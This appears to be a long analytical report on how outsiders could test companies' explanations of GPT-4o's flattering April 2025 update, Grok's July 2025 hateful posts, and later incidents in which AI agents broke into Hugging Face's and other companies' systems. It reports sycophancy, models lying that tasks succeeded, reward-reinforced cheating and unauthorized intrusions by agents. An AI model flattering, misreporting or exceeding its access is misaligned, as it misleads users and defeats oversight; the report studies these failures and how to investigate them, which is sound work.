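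In another experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. GPT-4o's flattery in April was much more widespread. If the thumbs signal caused it, either many kinds of user must have approved of flattery, or the model must have extended the behaviour well beyond the users who rewarded it.

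These experiments may also help explain why OpenAI's tests looked good. Williams and colleagues ran standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks on their trained models, and the scores often barely changed. In the 2 per cent experiment they did not change at all. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April. A standard one might have missed a fault limited to certain users or topics, but it would have been more likely to catch a fault that users described as obvious.

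Williams and colleagues tried to offset the effect of user ratings by mixing in safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, although the models did better on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but it sometimes had odd effects. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from travelling. The safety examples covered different conversations from the ones that users rated, whereas OpenAI's primary signal presumably scored the same answers as the thumbs signal, which should make it a stronger check on user ratings.

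The main weakness is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed many of them to reward bad answers. In most runs, the model also had little else to learn from. The experiments show that ratings can make a model sycophantic or worse, but they cannot be used to estimate how much sycophancy thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would add to GPT-4o. The models were also old and small by 2026 standards.

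Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a far smaller effect with a different kind of reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model, on scores from an AI judge that followed written criteria. They chose 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, one version of the criteria promoted it and another its opposite. To promote social harmony, they told the judge to reward answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

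After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test answers, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The direction was the same for all 20 values, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 20 values chosen at random, by contrast, promoting the value sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it. The gap was 1.7 points at step 500 and was still growing when training ended, so longer training might have produced a larger one. An outsider comparing two such versions would need about 4,300 answers from each to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference, whereas April's change was obvious to ordinary users within days.

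The same team also found evidence for a rival cause, memory. They gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, including by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question, the increase shrank to 2.4 points.

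OpenAI had reported no evidence that memory had a broad effect, but agreement increased in all 14 models, which makes a broad effect more plausible. However, the profiles were synthetic, and ChatGPT may store and present information about users quite differently. The experiment also did not test whether the April update's memory changes increased agreement more than ChatGPT's existing memory did.

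OpenAI mainly suspected a combination of changes, and none of these experiments recreated that combination. A closer test would start with an open model that already has a primary reward, add a reward based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and vary memory and fresher data separately and together. Outsiders could do this on a small scale, though they would have to guess how much weight OpenAI gave each signal.

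### What instructions can do to Grok's answers

Changing a system prompt requires no training, so experiments on Grok's instructions should be much easier than those that involve training a model. The New York Times came closest to testing xAI's account. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The reporters repeated them under the different system prompts xAI had used over time.

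When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics" under the prompt from 16 May. Under the prompt from 6 July, which allowed politically incorrect claims, it answered that the data suggested the left. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a Times passage reporting that, across all the questions, more answers had moved to the right than to the left by 11 July, but about a third had moved to the left. The instructions clearly affected Grok's answers, but not always in the direction their wording suggests. A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

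The Times could run this test because xAI had published the prompts. The three lines xAI blamed were not in the published history, and The Decoder does not mention them in its description of the test. Survey questions also differ from the hateful X threads where Grok posted its worst replies, so a prompt could make Grok abusive in those threads without changing its answers about taxes or abortion.

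There is also a little evidence that the permission to make politically incorrect claims was not enough by itself to cause the praise of Hitler. The Decoder reports that xAI restored the permission on 15 July and mentions no new praise of Hitler afterwards, but by then xAI had replaced the model and said it was filtering hate speech.

A CNN correspondent's informal test comes closer to the July behaviour. Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that she paid for the upgraded versions of Grok, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and asked each whether people should be careful around Jews. All three gave straightforward, non-hateful answers. When she added a short instruction about tone, only Grok produced antisemitic text.

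She explicitly asked for a white nationalist tone, and none of xAI's three lines contained such a request. But in one of them, reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI told Grok to understand the tone of a post and "reflect that in your response". In a white nationalist's thread, that is nearly the same instruction as hers. Similar wording had different effects on different chatbots, which also counts against the broad reading of xAI's claim that the fault was independent of the language model. A few conversations cannot show whether the difference came from the models' training, their system prompts or their filters.

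Grok also copies a user's tone in ordinary threads. *@GrokSet* (2026), a study of Grok's conversations with users on X, includes one in which a user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok swore back in a similar style and correctly explained that heat affects proteins in the muscle. It made no hateful claim, so matching the tone of a thread does not by itself explain praise of Hitler. The example also does not show whether an instruction or training made Grok reply this way.

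Other experiments show that short changes to a prompt can shift a model's politics. *Don't Change My View* (2025) compared Grok 4's long published prompt with a copy edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggested that a method for detecting ideological bias that had worked on short artificial prompts also worked on this longer one. However, the edit was an open request for a worldview, while xAI's lines were requests for candour, a matching tone and engaging replies.

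Experts disagreed about whether instructions were enough to explain the posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised by them, because language models first learn from unfiltered online text. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), he said the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. An expert in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He said that if one prompt had been all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that would be like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". He seems to have been discussing the published prompt, not the three lines xAI later blamed, and neither expert reported an experiment.

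### How outsiders could test the three lines

xAI published all eleven retired instructions in its July thread, and its repository contains the published prompts from before and after the change of 6 July. An outsider could combine these and give them to a Grok model through the API. The right model would be the version of Grok 3 that was running on 8 July. If nobody can still call it, the closest available version would have to do.

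| Instructions | Question the condition would answer |
|---|---|
| Published prompt from before 6 July | How often does Grok write hateful replies without either change? |
| The same, plus all eleven retired lines | Do the revived instructions increase the rate? |
| The same, plus only the three blamed lines | Are those three enough? |
| The same, plus only the other eight lines | Do these contribute as well? |
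| The same, plus July's published lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims | Could xAI's other change have caused the posts? |
| The same, plus both July sets | Do the two sets strengthen each other? |

A further condition could test one of xAI's fixes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that xAI added the line "You never parrot the crap from context" on 12 July. If adding that line alone reduced the rate, the result would support xAI's claim that Grok had been following the thread too closely.

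*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) offers a systematic way to find changes to a prompt that would change the character of the output, such as its political leaning. Applied to Grok, this method could show whether the whole instruction about tone matters or only the part telling Grok to reflect that tone.

The test should use real threads from 8 July where users saved them. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that the way researchers write test prompts can change a model's measured politics. In 15 of 18 settings, Grok 4.3 gave answers further from neutral when the prompts were built from a fixed template than when a language model wrote them. The test should also include innocent threads, since Engadget reported that some of Grok's Nazi references were unprompted. If the three lines produced hateful replies only in hateful threads, they would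 explain only some of the posts.

Web search should be off, because the model might otherwise pick up the name "MechaHitler" from the web, as Grok 4 did according to the statement Willison quoted.

Recent versions of Grok provide a useful baseline. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had a simulated user tell several chatbots that history judges the Nazis too harshly, then press them for an opinion. Grok condemned Nazism as strongly as the scale allowed in every answer, just as it did for a neutral user. If the same model praised Hitler after someone added the retired lines, those lines would be a very plausible cause. The audit also found that graders need to see the conversation, because many final answers were just "Yes" to the question of whether Nazism was evil, and scoring them without the question had made Grok look less critical of Nazism than it was.

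The test would need few replies if the effect is large. If the three lines raise the rate of hateful replies from 1 to 10 per cent, about 100 replies in each condition would usually be enough to detect the increase. If other instructions already produce a rate of 6 per cent and the three lines raise it to 10, the test would need about 720 in each condition. Giving the same instructions and threads to other companies' models would help show how much the fault depended on Grok's own model.

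### What a successful or failed recreation would mean

If Grok became hateful with the three lines and not without them, they would be a possible cause of the July posts. xAI's account would then be more credible, particularly if the replies shared peculiarities of the 8 July replies, such as comments about Jewish surnames. But July's published lines might also make Grok hateful, and outsiders would still have only xAI's word that the three lines were in Grok's prompt that day.

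A failure would be harder to interpret, because several things could hide a real effect. The available model might have had more safety training since July, or xAI might filter replies from the API. The retired lines might also work only in a certain position in the prompt, or alongside posts that Grok fetched from X and nobody saved.

Some failures to reproduce the hateful replies would still count against xAI's explanation. If the original version of Grok 3, with all eleven lines in place and no added filters, wrote no hateful replies in 300 attempts on the original threads, the true rate under those conditions would probably be below 1 per cent. xAI could still be right that the lines contributed, but it would have to explain what else made the hateful replies so easy to provoke.

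OpenAI's account is much harder to weaken this way. If someone trained an open model on thumbs-up clicks and it did not become sycophantic, OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o started from different weights, that its users clicked on different things, or that the thumbs signal did harm only in combination with the other changes. Each reply would be reasonable, but outsiders could not check any of them without OpenAI's training records.

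## What employees, court cases and regulators have brought out

OpenAI still keeps its training records internal, but many employees saw the April update being developed, and some have since talked to reporters. Courts and regulators can also order a company to hand over records. So far, employees have revealed more about the withdrawn version of GPT-4o than courts have.

### HH and GG

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give the most detailed account from inside OpenAI in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, while others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

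According to the investigation, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each made slightly differently. The company picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check" and found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to go back to GG, a version from late March. On Monday the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong.

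Hill and Valentino-DeVries have better sources for some of this than for the rest.

| Claim in the investigation | Who vouches for it | Compared with OpenAI's posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023 | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, by name | New |
| Users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily | Four unnamed employees | Confirms the good A/B result, adds daily return |
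| Model Behavior thought HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team | Confirms that OpenAI overruled its testers |
| Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy | Three unnamed employees | Hard to square with OpenAI's statement that no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Training gave too much weight to conversations users liked | Nobody cited | Repeats the thumbs explanation without its hedges |
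| OpenAI went back to GG | Nobody cited | Identifies what OpenAI called "an earlier version" |
| GG was sycophantic too | Partly a public post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Puts the rollback in doubt as a cure |

The Slack channel matters most for OpenAI's credibility. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, quotes OpenAI's statement that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". If three employees remember a channel about exactly that problem, the statement looks narrow at best, though it could still be literally true. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Perhaps they did so in the channel, while testers criticized only HH's tone in their formal notes. The investigation places the channel before the decision to release HH but gives no date.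 OpenAI could easily clear this up, since Slack messages are timestamped.

### Daily return as a measure of success

OpenAI's posts mentioned usage patterns as one thing its A/B tests record, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important metric. Turley said that tracking such numbers had been "controversial at the time" OpenAI started, because researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations and not about how many people used the product. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the practice, saying that when people return, it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

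It is reasonable to measure whether people return to a chatbot, but they may also return because it flatters them. HH did well on both approval and return. Anyone reading the results in April would have seen two separate reasons to release it, but both results could have reflected the same fault.

OpenAI already had some evidence that more use was not always good for users. Its safety researchers and a team at M.I.T. had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so this does not prove that the chatbot harmed them. The safety researchers proposed reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorously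 designed. The proposal lapsed for months.

OpenAI also kept using the measure after HH. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. OpenAI had promised in May to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results looked good. The memo shows that the pressure to increase use remained, but not that OpenAI broke this promise.

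### A second way for flattery to get in

OpenAI blamed a reward signal used in training, but its explanation leaves out another possible cause. It chose HH from several finished candidates partly because users liked it in the A/B tests, and choosing on that basis could favour flattery even if the training did not.

OpenAI could, hypothetically, have built six candidates without any thumbs signal, with small differences in their recipes making them flatter users in 25, 28, 30, 33, 37 and 45 per cent of answers. If the candidates were otherwise equally good and users enjoyed flattery, the last one would win the A/B test. The released version would then flatter users in 45 per cent of answers, compared with an average of 33 per cent across the candidates, and examining its reward signals would not reveal why. Neither OpenAI nor the Times proposes this as the cause of April's sycophancy, and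 both this selection effect and the thumbs signal could have contributed.

The rejected candidates might be the best evidence OpenAI has. If only some of them were trained with the thumbs signal, the company could give them all the same questions and compare how often they flatter. This would require no new training, but it would not be a proper ablation, because the candidates' training probably differed in several ways. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether OpenAI kept the candidates or how they differed.

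### Why GG weakens the case for the rollback

Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". HH was the latest, so he meant at least one earlier update too. The investigation counts GG among them but cites no test that measured GG's flattery. It explains that OpenAI did not roll back past GG because the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

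OpenAI's posts described the restored version as more balanced. The company's chief executive seems to have found that version too sycophantic, but users who read the posts had no reason to suspect this.

OpenAI says the thumbs signal was new in April. Unless the company had already used the same clicks in some other way, the signal can explain at most the difference between GG and HH.

The problem may have started before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said on the record that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Since GG was not released until late that month, some of these people had probably been talking to its predecessor.

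### Forty employees and one finding

According to the investigation, various teams examined the ingredients of HH and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's post of 2 May. But the newspaper, which had 40 inside sources, gives no source for this finding, so the agreement does not confirm OpenAI's explanation.

The sources' accounts would confirm OpenAI's explanation if the sources had reached it separately. But suppose three engineers studied HH, decided that the thumbs signal was to blame, and told 30 colleagues. A reporter who later interviewed all 30 would have 30 accounts of one analysis, and they would all repeat any mistake in it. The investigation also appeared almost seven months after OpenAI's post, so employees could have learned the explanation from the company blog.

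Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior at OpenAI, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback, according to Georgetown Law. She was well placed to know what OpenAI believed, but it is unclear from the remark whether she had seen an experiment or only heard the result.

Employees' accounts are much better evidence of events they saw than of what caused the sycophancy. Someone who used the Slack channel knows that it existed. The four employees who described HH's A/B results may all have read the same dashboard, so they cannot rule out an error in it, but they can confirm which results the people who approved the release had. An engineer who had retrained HH without the thumbs signal and counted the flattering answers could provide real evidence about the cause, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite no one who did this.

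In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed questions that OpenAI had left open, including who authorised the release, how the update scored on the company's safety tests, and what OpenAI did to check its corrections. The investigation answers these only in part. It reports that Turley oversaw the update and that "performance metrics won out over vibes", but it does not say who made the final decision or give any of the scores.

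### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

A court can demand such details, and people who blame GPT-4o for deaths and breakdowns have filed many lawsuits. The first to attract wide attention was *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had talked to ChatGPT about suicide and died in April 2025. His parents sued in August, claiming among other things that the product was defectively designed and that OpenAI had failed to warn of its dangers. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in its answer to the suit that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

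More suits followed in November. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve suits, including *Raine*, as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and that Adam's father opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. In the meantime, neither side could file a discovery motion, which asks a judge to make the other side hand over evidence. Lawyers still had to negotiate in good faith over evidence they had already requested.

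In April a federal judge let a separate suit on behalf of Stein-Erik Soelberg continue. Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. By June the California proceeding covered at least 18 suits, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more people filed claims in San Francisco on 14 October, and that their lawyers expect these claims to join the California proceeding. There appears to have been no trial and no ruling on whether GPT-4o was defective.

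### Which version the lawsuits are about

HH was in general use for only about three days, and the deaths in the best-known cases happened before or after that. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before its release. Alice Carrier, a web developer in Montreal whose mother sued in June 2026, died on 2 July 2025, and Soelberg died that August. Some of these people may have talked to HH for a day or two, but their families' complaints cover months of conversations with several versions of GPT-4o. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT was dangerously agreeable with vulnerable people even without the April update.

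The plaintiffs' lawyers have not always distinguished between versions of the model. In their request to group the first eight cases, which is attached to the court's order, they wrote that all involved the "same AI product (and even version)", although the name GPT-4o covered many versions. The request is one side's argument, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) points out, and the lawyers wanted the cases to look alike. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes a passage from the federal ruling on Soelberg's estate that even calls the model "GPT-o4".

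The complaints' allegations about how OpenAI built the model mostly concern the original launch in May 2024. Suits filed in November 2025 allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. This could be relevant to GPT-4o's general tendency to agree with people, but it has little bearing on a change OpenAI made eleven months later.

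The plaintiffs name sycophancy as one of the design defects, so their lawyers have a reason to ask for the records of HH and GG. But jurors could find that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic and that this contributed to a death without deciding which reward signal, if any, made the model sycophantic. They may never get that far on the product claims. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI has described ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service", and product liability law traditionally covers products, not services.

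### What a copyright case preserved

The court order that did most to preserve evidence from this period came from a copyright case unrelated to the rollback. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for infringement and wanted to see what ChatGPT had written. On 13 May 2025, two weeks after the rollback, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep, "on a going forward basis", all the output logs it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

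The order came too late for any HH conversation that OpenAI had already erased. But OpenAI normally took up to 30 days to erase a chat after its user deleted it, so the order may have preserved some deleted chats from late April. Chats that nobody had deleted would probably have been kept anyway. Wang ended OpenAI's duty to preserve logs in October, and CCStartup's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025) reports that, with a few exceptions, OpenAI did not have to keep logs created after 26 September.

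The large sample of chat logs that the publishers won does not include HH's conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs and that a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the logs run from December 2022 to November 2024, so they stop about five months before HH. They also exclude deleted and temporary chats, and are covered by a strict confidentiality order. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that it had deleted logs and hidden its tools for searching them.

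Researchers could still use logs from HH's three days to measure how often it flattered people in ordinary conversations. With logs from GG as well, they could estimate how much worse HH was. To learn why, they would need HH's weights, its reward settings and the rejected candidates, none of which Wang's order mentions. No public order in the GPT-4o cases appears to require OpenAI to keep them.

### State attorneys general

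State governments have asked for more relevant records. On 12 June 2026, attorneys general from 42 states served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, that covered sycophancy and user retention among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a similar connection between a flattering model and a company that measured success by how often people returned. Investigators who obtained HH's A/B results and the Slack channel could check the recollections of up to seven anonymous employees, some of whom may have vouched for both. They would not have to publish what they found unless they used it in court.

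Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, and eight more states followed on 14 October with separate suits that share long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also argue that some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion show that OpenAI was manipulating users to keep them engaged. HH does not clearly support this claim about motive. The four employees' account suggests that OpenAI knew HH brought people back more often, but that does not mean anyone wanted it to flatter them. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, after vocal users complained.

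### Official questions about Grok

Officials in several countries reacted to Grok's July posts within days. On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan and religious values, and prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the same day that he would report Grok to the European Commission for abusing Polish politicians. In the United States, members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk to condemn the antisemitic posts.

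These steps differ in what they can bring out. A letter from individual members of Congress is only a request, and a blocking order keeps people from seeing posts but doesn't produce an explanation of them. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission can demand documents from X, inspect its offices, require explanations of its algorithms, and fine it for giving false answers. French prosecutors can go further. They were already investigating X when Grok falsely claimed in November 2025 that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, and they added those statements to the case. In February 2026, police searched X's offices in Paris.

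Such a search could in principle reach prompt histories and access logs, but prosecutors do not normally publish what they seize. None of these measures required xAI to tell the public who had edited Grok's prompt in May.

In a separate lawsuit between the two companies, OpenAI accused xAI of directing employees to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that messages about "every aspect of xAI's business" had gone through them. OpenAI is a rival with an interest in making this accusation, and its filing concerned competition, not Grok's prompts. If the accusation is true, any messages in which xAI's staff discussed the May edit and the motive for it may be gone. A log of the prompt change at 3:15 that morning would be a separate record, and whoever holds it could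 identify the account that made the edit, though not necessarily the person who asked for it.

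## Investigations in which outsiders were given records or access

No outsider appears to have published an investigation of the 2025 rollbacks based on internal records. OpenAI opened some of its records to outsiders after a different incident, in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The inquiry that followed illustrates what outsiders can establish with access, and how much their findings depend on which records a company hands over.

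### How the Hugging Face inquiry worked

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a report on the incident, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published another. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, respectively, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR conducted the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

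OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. These dates left out related activity during training since May and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

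The investigators could not run the internal research model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had roughly grey-box access, which included detailed logs with the models' written reasoning but no weights or training records.

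### Who chose the records

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had used. When the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. It had found the transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method that can miss undiscovered steps.

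METR checked the selection of transcripts against the message board by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR traced only three of those to their transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and found six, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. It concluded that the selection contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

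OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search similar to one they had proposed. This time they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their transcripts, though the share for all messages could be as low as about 95 per cent. Because many transcripts have gaps, METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

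The inquiry was originally due to end on 31 July. If it had, its conclusions would have rested on less than a third of the activity. METR says it substantially expanded and revised its report after each later visit. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra records, but the investigators could show that those records were needed only because they had a second source to compare with the first.

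The same check would work for GPT-4o. Many users saved conversations from the days when the update that made the model flatter users was live. If OpenAI gave investigators a set of logs from those days, they could ask 100 of these users for permission to look for their conversations in the logs. Logs that left out the embarrassing cases would probably fail this check, because OpenAI would not have chosen the sample.

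### Which of OpenAI's claims METR could confirm

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover confirming the report's contents. But several of OpenAI's statements came up in METR's work.

| OpenAI's claim | What METR found |
|---|---|
| An internal research model was mainly responsible | Confirmed: it accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack |
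| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July | Supported by the transcripts, which show the agents losing access then |
| The transcripts were unredacted | METR noticed no sign of redaction |
| METR's data covered at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorized messages on the system that hosted the board | Consistent with what METR saw, but not carefully checked |
| METR was missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | Not checked: METR saw one transcript from before 6 July |
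| Training had reinforced some of the behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |

The claim about training is the one most like OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It says training then reinforced this behaviour, which "may have contributed" to the incident. OpenAI published charts of the trend, which it did not do for the thumbs signal, and says it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding. But METR had no training records it could use to test the claim.

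Some evidence was also lost before the investigators arrived. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system the agents had been using for messages, which erased the earlier messages. The people leading the response did not yet know how important those messages were. Repairs can unintentionally destroy evidence, so a company should copy a faulty system before fixing it.

### The limits METR stated

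Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Three people could not read them all in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

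OpenAI could redact anything non-public from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR paraphrased other excerpts. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Readers must trust METR on this, but they know that someone outside OpenAI saw the missing material and judged whether it mattered.

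METR also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. Investigators who need a company's permission for their next inquiry will always face some pressure of this kind.

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on the open model gpt-oss-120b under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR broader access for an inquiry into incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR would have eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic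 employees could share confidential information with it.

Anthropic had already reviewed 141,006 test sessions itself. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* says the company had overlooked a set of sessions, one of which contained a fourth incident. A large internal review can therefore miss evidence even when no one intends to hide it.

Reviewers with access can also disagree with a developer in public. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted text.

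### A postmortem that readers could partly test

A developer can also publish enough technical detail for outsiders to test part of its account without any special access. Anthropic did this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which explained why some of Claude's answers had become worse that August and September. It blamed three faults in how it served the models:

- Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs.
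- A misconfiguration on some servers could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that prepares code for a particular chip, could return the wrong candidates for the next word.

Anthropic published a short program that reproduced the compiler bug. Programmers with the right chips and software could run the program to confirm that the bug could have caused bad answers, but not to find out how many it had caused. Users who had saved answers with stray characters could compare them with the dates Anthropic gave. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that 16 per cent of requests to one model went to the wrong servers in the worst hour, or its assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand.

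Anthropic had an easier task than OpenAI would have had, because a few lines of code can reproduce a compiler bug but not the effects of training. OpenAI could still have published a set of test questions with answers from the withdrawn model and from the same model retrained without the thumbs signal. Readers could not have regenerated the answers, but they could have graded them for flattery and checked whether the difference was as large as OpenAI claimed. xAI could have done the same for July with much less effort by publishing the replies from the ablations it said it had run.

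### What an investigator would need for a withdrawn model

To test an explanation of a withdrawn model properly, an investigator would need six kinds of record:

1. *The weights.* With these, the investigator can ask the faulty model new questions, including ones the company never tried.
2. *The exact prompt.* This means the full text the model received, with any memories, search results or hidden analysis.
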